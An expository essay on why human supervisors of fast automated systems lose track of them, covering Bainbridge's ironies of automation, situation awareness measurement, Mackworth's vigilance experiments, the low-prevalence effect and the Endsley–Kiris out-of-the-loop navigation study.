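# Why people who supervise fast automated systems lose track of them: overload, situation awareness and disengagement

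## What is asked of a person who supervises a fast automated system

Many automated systems have a person supervising them. Software at a bank scores payments for signs of fraud, and an analyst reviews the payments it stops. A car steers itself along a motorway, and the driver must take over when the system reaches its limits. Researchers in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that deals with people working with machines, have studied such jobs since the mid-twentieth century. Their newest subject is the oversight of artificial intelligence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring how an AI system runs and what it produces, and intervening when the risks call for it. They note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems because technical safeguards cannot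 remove every risk.

Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, argue that a person working alone will struggle with one part of the job, reflecting on what the system does, because of cognitive overload and a lack of situation awareness. Their examples are a fraud detector that analyses thousands of records every second and a car that abruptly hands control back to its driver. They add that people may lose focus or lack the motivation to engage when situations that call for moral reflection are rare.

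They make this claim in a few sentences of their chapter, report no experiment on it, and cite a 2020 study by van der Waa and colleagues for the remark about motivation. They then move on to their own proposal, a system in which person and machine reflect together. So the claim is plausible but remains an assertion. It also combines several mechanisms, since a person could have too much information, too little notice or too little to do without having the other problems.

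The underlying concern of Jonker and colleagues is meaningful human control, an idea they take from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. It requires that a system respond to human moral reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it. A supervisor who can stop the system but cannot follow what it is doing does not meet that standard. Jonker and colleagues also do not want to leave the judging to the machine, which they think may lack the nuance to interpret moral values.

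### The terms and their neighbours

Several terms in this field overlap in ordinary speech, and the evidence is hard to read unless they stay apart.

A socio-technical system is a machine together with the people who work with it and the organisation that sets their rules, staffing and targets. If a bank halves the time its analysts get for each fraud case, the socio-technical system gets worse even though the software has not changed. The supervisor is the person who watches an automated system and whose task is to correct it, stop it or take over from it. An analyst who can release a payment blocked by the fraud software supervises that software, while a customer whose payment passes through it only uses it.

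Cognitive overload occurs when a task demands more attention, memory or time than the person has. An air traffic controller may be working as hard as she can to keep track of twelve aircraft, but she is overloaded only when she can no longer do so, for example when a thirteenth arrives and she forgets the first.

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. IEEE's introductory page *Situational Awareness* gives its three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A driver perceives brake lights ahead, comprehends that the traffic has stopped, and anticipates reaching the last car in about five seconds. Attention alone does not guarantee situation awareness, since a driver can look straight at the brake lights and draw no conclusion from them. *Toward a Theory of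 Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) names attention and working memory as the critical limits on how much of a situation an operator can take in and interpret.

A low workload does not guarantee awareness. A pilot quoted in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* recalled that in older cockpits "the workload was high but you were always aware" of events. According to the same paper, computer screens and automated flight management gave crews less to do with their hands and eyes, but crews needed more discipline and thought to oversee the functions they no longer performed.

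Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals during a long watch. A night guard who notices every flicker on his screens is vigilant, but he has little situation awareness if he cannot tell which door a flicker corresponds to or what is likely to happen next.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, so light checking is not always complacent. An editor who checks one page in fifty after a spell-checker that hardly ever errs is using her time well, but she would be complacent if it got a word wrong on every page. People often confuse complacency with automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A pilot is complacent if he stops scanning the engine gauges because the warning system has always worked. He shows automation bias if he shuts down the engine because a warning light comes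 on, even though every gauge in front of him reads normal.

Disengagement is the withdrawal of attention or effort from the task, as when a radar operator takes out his phone. It differs from a loss of vigilance, in which the operator is still straining at the screen in the third hour but misses a blip anyway.

### Checking an answer and questioning the method

Reflection means stepping back to judge whether a system's output, or its way of deciding, is right, and it is slower than reaction. A driver who brakes because the car has failed to detect a lorry is reacting, and may reflect afterwards on whether the system should be used on that road at all.

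A supervisor may have to judge both whether a system's output is correct and what the system and the people running it ought to do. Suppose a detector blocks a payment and the analyst rings the customer, who confirms that somebody stole the card. The call shows that the output was correct, but it can't settle whether the detector ought to weigh a customer's postcode, or whether the bank ought to freeze accounts before speaking to anyone. Jonker and colleagues similarly distinguish the functional aspects of a task from the values at stake in it. They argue that reflecting on values is harder because a value means different things to different people in different contexts, and there may be no common scale for weighing one value against another. For example, they mention three principles of fairness, under which the same goods can be divided in proportion to what each party put in, equally,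 or according to need.

Judging whether a decision is fair also takes different evidence from judging whether it is correct. Some fairness problems show up only across many decisions, so Gaube and colleagues assign the job of monitoring fairness between groups to people who review data collected over days or weeks. An analyst could handle every alert carefully, with plenty of time for each, and never learn that the detector stops one group's payments twice as often as another's. Speed therefore explains missed errors better than missed injustices. The examples Jonker and colleagues chose, the fast detector and the abrupt handover, fit the checking of outputs more closely than the moral reflection their chapter is about.

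### Time, understanding and motivation

To supervise usefully, a person needs enough time to act, enough understanding to know what to do, and enough motivation to do it.

The fraud detector works too fast for a person to review every record. Even at one thousand records a second, the low end of "thousands", it gets through 60,000 while an analyst spends a minute on one. The analyst sees only the alerts, the cases that the detector passes to a person. She can find false positives, which are alerts on cases where nothing is wrong, but she can't find fraud that the detector let through, because those cases never reach her.

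Even a fully alert person can fail to understand an automated system if they haven't been told what it does. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software forced the aircraft into a dive. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no new training, and neither the pilots nor their airlines knew the software existed.

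Of the three conditions, motivation is the easiest for organisations to take for granted. Gaube and colleagues list willingness, skill and awareness of the situation among the things a person needs to be able to intervene, and they warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also list authority, which the three conditions leave out. An analyst who has enough time, understands the case fully and wants to act still can't release a payment if her employer hasn't given her permission. In the worst arrangement they describe, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

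The conditions depend on one another. Understanding takes time to build, and people will not keep building it through hours when they don't need it. This is why overload can occur in the same job, and almost at the same moment, as underload, in which a task demands so little that attention drifts. For example, a driver half an hour into an automated stretch of motorway might have nothing to do for the first forty seconds of a minute, and her thoughts are elsewhere. Then a signal sounds, and she has to steer while finding out which lane she is in, how fast the cars behind are closing and why the system has stopped driving. Her average workload over the journey is very low, but that average doesn't describe any part of that minute well.

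The remedies for disengagement and overload conflict. Adding displays to keep the driver occupied during the quiet stretch also gives her more to read in an emergency. Removing displays to make the emergency easier to handle leaves even less to hold her attention beforehand.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how this kind of job arises is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

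She begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to design him out. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little thought given to supporting them. These are broadly monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling somebody more experienced, when it fails. In her view, removing the easy parts of the work also removes much of what made the difficult parts manageable.

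Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A formerly experienced operator who has spent his time watching an automatic controller may now be inexperienced. If the readings swing about when he takes over, he will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or his own last correction was clumsy, and the extra corrections add to his load. Bainbridge argues that he should be more skilled and less busy than average when he takes over, because something is wrong and unusual actions are necessary, but the automation has made him less skilled and the emergency makes him busier.

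Knowledge of the plant also depends on practice, because people retrieve what they use often and learn it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once must act on minimal information.

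The remaining task is monitoring, which is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, holds that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

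Bainbridge's most serious objection is that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. This problem does not depend on fatigue. If decisions can be fully specified, a computer can make them faster than a person and take more dimensions into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since a person whose judgement was not good enough for the job has no clear standard for judging the computer's results.

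Bainbridge writes that a job of pure monitoring is "very boring but very responsible" and offers no chance to acquire or keep the qualities needed to handle the responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

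The parts of this argument are not equally well supported. The claim that skills fade with disuse is empirical, but Bainbridge gives no rate for it, and the plant with the restless night shift is a single anecdote. The half-hour limit rests on laboratory studies of people watching for signals, and how far a control room resembles them is an open question. The objection about speed is closer to a deduction. It holds wherever a machine decides faster than a person can follow, whether in a power station or a bank, and only changing the task can avoid it. One change Bainbridge suggests is to make the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. She wants a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and she advises against building the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be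 unacceptable.

She still concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker go further and apply her method to the field of human factors itself, which they accuse of treating human variability as a fault to engineer away. In their account, real work always differs from the work that designers imagined, and systems mostly function because people adapt to the difference. If they are right, a supervisor who is reduced to watching can no longer make the adaptations that made a person worth having there.

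### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything

Bainbridge never used the term situation awareness, which spread through the field later, and some researchers think the field would have done better without it. In 2006 an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Saying that the crew had lost situation awareness doesn't explain the error if the only evidence of the loss is that they chose the wrong runway. Flach (1995) warned of this circular reasoning early on in *Situation Awareness*. He accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon that could prompt research into how a system's design affects performance. But he rejected it as a cause inside the operator's head, calling that a simple, easily understood wrong answer.

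In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended this criticism to complacency. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into anything measurable, are hard to falsify, and are applied to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

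The best reply to the charge of circularity is that one can measure awareness before anything goes wrong. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), a paper on people who direct groups of robots, describes the most common objective method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter pauses the task, blacks out the screen and asks questions on Endsley's three levels. In a driving simulator, these might be where the nearest car is, whether it is gaining, and whether the two cars will meet. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulation, so the score does not depend on whether the driver later crashes. A person can score badly and still avoid an accident, or score well and still make a mistake, and either result would count against a theory that links awareness to performance.

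A popular alternative way to measure situation awareness is to ask people after the task to rate themselves on ten items, usually from 1 to 7. The overall score is U − (D − S), where U is the sum of the ratings for understanding, D for the demands of the task and S for the attention the person had to give. Someone with U = 15, D = 9 and S = 20 scores 26. If the task gets busier and D rises to 18, the score falls to 17, even though the person's rating of their own understanding has not changed. The formula also does not compare the ratings with the facts. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a study that used this scale with people who monitored autonomous vehicles, acknowledges earlier evidence that parts of it overlap with perceived workload. A low score may therefore mean that the person lost track of the situation,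 or only that the task felt hard.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, counted 38 tools and found the most extensive evidence of validity for techniques that question people during the task, especially the freeze method. It also reported concerns about how usable these techniques are. The strength of the link between awareness and performance is less settled. Endsley argued in a 2019 synthesis that objective measures of awareness predict performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues replied in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that she had selected published effects by statistical significance, which inflates the estimate and makes the theory harder to falsify. A later meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a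 moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

A moderate association makes awareness worth measuring, but it is too weak for anyone to infer from a bad outcome that awareness was missing. The critics' point applies fully to accident inquiries, because nobody could pause events and question the driver just before the crash. Investigators have to rely on records of where the driver was looking, for how long, and when the driver's hands moved.

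## Watching for rare signals: the clock experiments

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited comes from research that began in 1943, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why British airborne radar operators were failing to spot German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews, the operators had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well, but on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as the watch went on.

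### The clock test

Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then built a laboratory version of the job, which he described in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the details. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, taking one equal step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step and moved twice as far. British military personnel watched the pointer and had to report each skip. There were twelve skips in twenty minutes, or about one step in a hundred. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

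*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection on this seemingly easy task fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes the early drop as drastic, which seems strong for a loss of a tenth, although a loss of that size would have mattered in the search for submarines in the Bay of Biscay.

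Mackworth also varied the conditions. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. In another version, participants had to listen for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting for the call made them worse at the clock overall, but when it came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. In a third version, a second board showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Participants had instructions to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but this had no effect. So people who had been missing skips could still detect them an hour into the watch, and a personal message improved their detection more than a briefing about danger did.

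Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. When the signal stayed in one place, such as a spot of light, detection declined slightly, and the decline was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. When the signal involved movement, detection declined more, and Teichner assumed that tired eyes accounted for the difference. Mackworth's pointer moved, so some of the decline on the clock may have been due to eye fatigue. Eye fatigue can't explain all of it, because a telephone message improved detection without resting the watchers' eyes.

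Teichner criticized the studies he pooled. Most gave participants little practice and did not properly measure how well they could detect the signal before the watch began. Many reported detections in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the part of the curve where performance changed fastest. He called the decline "more presumed than established". Researchers have since found it many times, but mostly in group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that a steep early fall followed by a flatter stretch describes groups well but rarely fits individuals. Relieving every watcher after thirty minutes will therefore be too late for some and earlier than necessary for others.

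### Misses that come from reluctance

A count of missed signals does not show why the observer missed them. To separate the possible reasons, psychologists use signal detection theory, which considers false alarms as well as misses. A hit is reporting a real signal, a miss is failing to report one, and a false alarm is reporting a signal when there was none.

The observer's sensitivity and response criterion determine how often each of these happens. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell signals from ordinary events. The response criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer reports a signal. An observer with a stricter criterion gives fewer false alarms but misses more signals.

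Suppose that every event leaves an impression of some strength on the observer. Ordinary events have an average strength of 0 and signals an average of 3, and both vary around their averages in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, which here is 3. An experimenter cannot observe the impressions but can work out d′ from the answers:

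d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Now suppose that a watch contains 2,100 events, of which 100 are signals. At first the observer reports everything stronger than 1.5. Later she becomes more reluctant and reports only what is stronger than 2.5. If each criterion applied to the whole watch, the results would be:

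| Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93 | 7 | 134 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 31 | 12 | 3.0 |

She now misses more than four times as many signals, although her eyesight and attention are as good as before. Her reluctance to report signals makes sense if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, because her total errors fall from 141 to 43. With these numbers, a criterion of 1.5 gives the fewest errors when half of all events are signals, and 2.5 gives the fewest when one event in twenty-one is. An observer who expects many signals and then finds that they are rare therefore has good reason to move from the first row to the second. Experimenters may have encouraged this shift, since Teichner notes that signals were usually much more frequent in the practice period than in the watch that followed. On a submarine patrol, a miss is far worse than a false alarm,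 so a criterion that minimises the number of errors would be a poor choice.

In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with hits while sensitivity stays about the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline in hits often reflects a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, perhaps because people form more realistic expectations of how often signals come. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come fast or people must compare each event with one held in memory.

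Teichner rejected this analysis for vigilance data, partly because observers make so few false alarms. The formula for d′ is unstable when the false-alarm rate is close to zero. If an observer gives one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary events, a second one lowers d′ by about 0.2, and if she gives none, d′ has no finite value. So there is good reason to distrust precise values of d′ from an easy task like the clock, and a finding that sensitivity did not change is often weaker than it sounds.

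Newer studies also account for lapses, moments when the observer is not taking in the display and would miss even an obvious signal. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study in which a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses all accompanied the decrement, and later studies with the same method in which only the criterion and lapses still predicted it. In a control room, telling reluctant watchers to report signals they are unsure of will catch more signals but also cause more false alarms, and it won't help a watcher whose attention has lapsed.

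### Rare targets

If rarity makes people reluctant to report signals, it should cause misses even without a long watch. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner examined this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate quadrupled when they cut the share of trials with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in several laboratory studies missed at least 40 percent of targets when 10 percent of trials or fewer had one.

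Searchers in these experiments can look for longer than Mackworth's participants could. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in the older vigilance studies were brief, whereas a screening image stays in view until the searcher decides to move on. A searcher who misses a gun in a suitcase could therefore have kept looking.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. They inspect less of the image before answering "nothing there", and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many of the resulting misses involve targets they never inspected. People may also get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key. Another explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured mind-wandering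 in 60 members of the public who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and concluded that it was the main reason for missing the rare ones. Both explanations could be true of the same error, since a person whose mind is wandering may also give up on an image early. But they suggest different remedies, because making people look for longer does little for someone who looks without thinking about what she sees.

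Experts also miss rare signals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays showing cancer and 50 without it to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer would remain about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session. This is strong evidence because the images were identical, but the two settings differed in more than prevalence, since a radiologist might well try harder on a set of research cases than on an ordinary working day.

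According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), airport security officers also show the low-prevalence effect, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95 percent. That figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, because it isn't compared with the miss rate of the same screeners searching for the same objects when they were common.

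The effect has also proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven manipulations, including pairing searchers, forcing them to slow down and mixing common targets in with rare ones. The only one that helped was interrupting the ordinary trials with bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. Detection of rare targets rose, but so did false alarms, as we would expect if the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* examined a related idea, planting test cases among the real ones, and found no gain in sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

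These results are a problem for people who supervise machines. An automated system's errors become rarer as it improves, so the supervisor of a very good system is always watching for rare errors.

### Four theories of the decline

The rarity of signals can explain why people become reluctant or give up early, but not why their attention gets worse over a watch. Psychologists have at least four theories about that decline.

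Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard mental work. On their account, attention draws on a limited supply, and keeping watch uses it up faster than it can recover. Performance should therefore decline faster on a harder task, and a rest should reverse the decline. Offering people money might persuade them to use the attention they have left, but it couldn't replenish the supply.

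There is good evidence that keeping watch is hard work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a three-hour experiment by Frankenhaeuser and colleagues in which levels of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during a supposedly understimulating watch, as they did during a hectic task with buttons, levers and pedals. In another study, people's ratings of their fatigue rose by 120 percent over a 40-minute watch. People also tend to give vigilance tasks higher workload ratings than mental arithmetic. These findings don't prove that some mental resource has run out, since a task can be exhausting from start to finish without performance falling.

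According to the underload theories, the task is so undemanding that people get bored, begin to do it mindlessly and turn their attention to their own thoughts. A more varied or demanding task should therefore help, as should a reward that makes the task more interesting or a break that relieves the monotony. Early versions were based on falling arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that they could not explain why people find watching so tiring and stressful. Later versions based on mind-wandering avoid that problem, and people do report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on.

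David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed in 2015 that a person's total attention stays constant but their control over where it goes weakens. Hemmerich and colleagues explain that in this account mind-wandering is the mind's default state, which people must continually override to keep their attention on a task. As control weakens, more attention goes to other thoughts. Performance should decline sooner on a hard task than on an easy one because the hard task leaves less attention to spare, and a break should let control recover. Reward should help if it persuades people to keep exerting control.

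The fourth theory, from Robert Kurzban and colleagues in 2013, explains the decline as a change in what seems worth doing. People weigh the benefit of carrying on against the value of whatever else they could be doing, perhaps without being aware of it. The longer they go without finding anything, the less worthwhile carrying on seems. Reward matters more in this theory than in the others, because a large enough payment should keep the task more worthwhile than the alternatives. Difficulty should matter only as far as it makes the task less worthwhile. The theory also implies that a phone within reach could make someone a worse watcher even if she never picks it up.

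### Testing the theories with breaks, difficulty and reward

All four theories predict that a break will help, so evidence that breaks help doesn't favor one theory over another. A break did help in Mackworth's experiment, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes an early study in which people's responses kept slowing during a watch until an interruption after 40 minutes made them faster.

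Studies of task difficulty give mixed support for depletion. The decline is steeper when events come quickly, even if signals make up the same share of them, which supports depletion. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) also cites experiments in which tasks that used two kinds of short-term memory produced larger declines than tasks that used one. But people have sometimes done better on a watch when they had a second task or when the targets varied more, which is evidence against depletion.

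The number of displays has had equally inconsistent effects. Harry Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once and found that detection fell from the first signal onward. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the participants missed a fair number of signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the problem perplexing. One possible explanation is that performance holds up best at moderate difficulty. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study by members of their own group in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load. They add that the result does not always replicate, so it's too early to design a job around it.

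*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested the control theory more directly and reports that control weakened over the same period as vigilance. But Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as relatively small, and they mention another study in which control did not decline. They also find the theory vague about why control should weaken if resources stay constant. The theory's explanation is that people settle into less effortful ways of doing the task because a target is so unlikely, which is close to Kurzban's theory.

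Reward should be the best test of whether watchers have run out of attention or merely lost interest. Money should do little in the first case, but in the second it should restore performance for as long as it keeps coming. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch improve performance, but only briefly. Mackworth's telephone message also shows that people in the second hour could still do better. So the simplest depletion theory is wrong, because people with no attention left couldn't respond to encouragement. But motivation alone doesn't easily explain why the improvement fades.

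To combine the theories, some researchers suggest that the brain has a small reserve of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, and draws on it for short efforts when the task seems worth it. This would account for a burst that fades. It could also explain why some studies found that low blood sugar did not affect sustained attention, since the reserve might make up the shortfall. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that researchers still need to establish whether the brain's sugar supply helps cause the decline at all.

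Motivation therefore explains part of the decline, but in the reward studies it produced only a temporary recovery. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering different rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, but when reward favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger influence. An employer who pays supervisors more for catching errors can expect some benefit, but can also expect them to miss rare errors that they would have caught if such errors were common.

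Training may do more in some jobs. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider had people practise for several hundred trials, until they could recognise the signal almost automatically. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch, and declined only in tasks that still required deliberate effort. Such practice works when the signal always looks the same, as a skipping pointer does. It is less promising for a supervisor who has to notice a kind of error she has never seen.

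### Watches at work

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, has argued that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, the experimenter produces the decline by forcing people to keep watching something that doesn't matter to them, since they lose nothing if they miss a double jump. People at work often choose when to look at a display, have other things to do in between and care about the result.

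Breast screening gives this objection some support. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which the sensitivity of people reading mammograms did not decline with time, and they suggest that the high stakes may be the reason. The readers may also have benefited from setting their own pace, which helps in laboratory tasks too. But Evans and colleagues showed that radiologists in breast screening miss many cancers they would find if cancer were common. High stakes may prevent a decline over time but not the misses caused by rarity.

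The wartime radar operators are a counterexample to Hancock. They had real signals, real stakes and no experimenter, and they still got worse as their watches went on. But they worked in aircraft, where other strains could have contributed. In a more controlled study by Johnson and McMenemy, American soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours of simulated sentry duty and fired a rifle simulator at silhouettes of enemy troops. They took longer to detect targets as time went on, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Hemmerich and colleagues also point to declining detection in surveillance work and among drivers of automated cars.

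*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* extends the list to air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and airport baggage screening. Evidence from such settings makes it hard to dismiss the decrement as a laboratory product, but its size and timing in any particular job remain uncertain. Mackworth's participants had 36 signals an hour, while the supervisor of a reliable machine might go for days without one, which is longer than any laboratory watch.

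The decline is hard to measure in such jobs because nobody records the signals that a supervisor missed. An employer can plant test cases with known answers, as Evans and colleagues did. But if the employer plants them often enough to get a quick result, errors are no longer rare, and the test changes the condition it is supposed to measure.

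## Taking over when an automated aid fails: the 1995 navigation experiment

When an automated system fails, its supervisor must notice the failure and then take over the system's work. People tend to do that work worse than if they had been doing it by hand all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The loop is the cycle of looking at a situation, choosing an action, carrying it out and seeing the result. An operator leaves the loop when a machine selects and carries out the actions for her.

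Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would have trouble taking over from automation because their skills would have faded and they would lack a current picture of the plant. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what operators lose when they rely on automation.

### The experiment

Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Endsley and Kiris varied how much of each decision the program handled. Some participants decided everything themselves. With decision support, the program made a recommendation and the participant chose. At the next two levels, the program chose, but it either needed the participant's consent to act or acted unless the participant vetoed the choice. Under full automation, the program chose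 and acted while the participant watched. Researchers call these steps levels of automation, an idea that goes back to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea machines.

Then the expert system failed, and all the participants had to decide unaided. Their task was now the same, so any difference between them had to come from what they had been doing before the failure. Those who had relied on the system took longer to decide, and those who had worked under full automation had the most difficulty.

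Endsley and Kiris also questioned participants about the situation, which let them distinguish perception of the facts from comprehension, the first two of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Participants with automation knew the facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Participants who had kept some control over the decisions lost less understanding than those under full automation.

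A supervisor who can recite all the readings on her screen may still be unready to take over when the automation fails. Similarly, a driver may know that her tank is a quarter full, that the next petrol station is 90 kilometres away and that the road climbs most of the way there, but not have concluded that she should turn back. She didn't need to while a program was choosing the route. If the program fails, she has to work it out herself, which takes time even though she already has every fact she needs.

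### Why understanding suffers

One of several explanations Endsley and Kiris considered is that automation makes people process information passively rather than actively. Someone choosing a route must compare the options and work out what each fact implies, while someone watching a program choose can take in the same facts without using them. Memory research gives this explanation some support. In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described the generation effect, in which people remember words better if they produced them than if they only read them.

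Automation can also reduce feedback. A pilot flying by hand feels through the controls how the aircraft responds, and may lose that information when the autopilot is flying. The operator may also check the system less, because her vigilance has declined or she has become complacent. Either would leave her with an outdated picture of the system. If she last looked closely five minutes ago, she has to find out what has changed since then before she can act safely.

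Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. Their participants still knew the facts, which suggests that they had kept looking at the display and that it had given them the information they needed. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on ruling out other causes, because the experiment did not observe how people processed the information. The task also gave the other explanations little chance to show an effect, since participants had nothing else to do and so had little reason to look away. An operator with other work might lose perception as well as comprehension.

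The problem may also take time to develop. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 young adults do three tasks from a simplified flight simulation: keeping a moving target centred, watching four gauges and managing fuel. Eighteen of them worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, then did everything by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. The other six never had automation. Afterwards, participants reported only 25 to 50 percent of the small deviations that the researchers had planted in the automated task, so they had not followed it closely. Yet the researchers found no significant loss of performance when people resumed manual control. Each task was automated for only six people, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss. Still, the result suggests that ten minutes of automation does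 much less harm than a long shift of it, at least in a task that people have just been practising.

### Complacency when there is other work to do

In a second experiment in the same report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people notice when an aid fails. Another 24 adults did the targeting and fuel tasks by hand while an automated aid watched the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the aid detected a fault, a red light came on and the aid corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the manual tasks, but warned them that the aid was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

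For half the participants, the aid's reliability stayed constant. In every block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. The researchers expected constant reliability to make people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who keep meeting a device in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it.

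The group with variable reliability soon detected more than 80 percent of the aid's misses, while detection in the group with constant reliability stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every block after the first. When the researchers switched the aid off for the last 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability improved but did not reach the other group's level.

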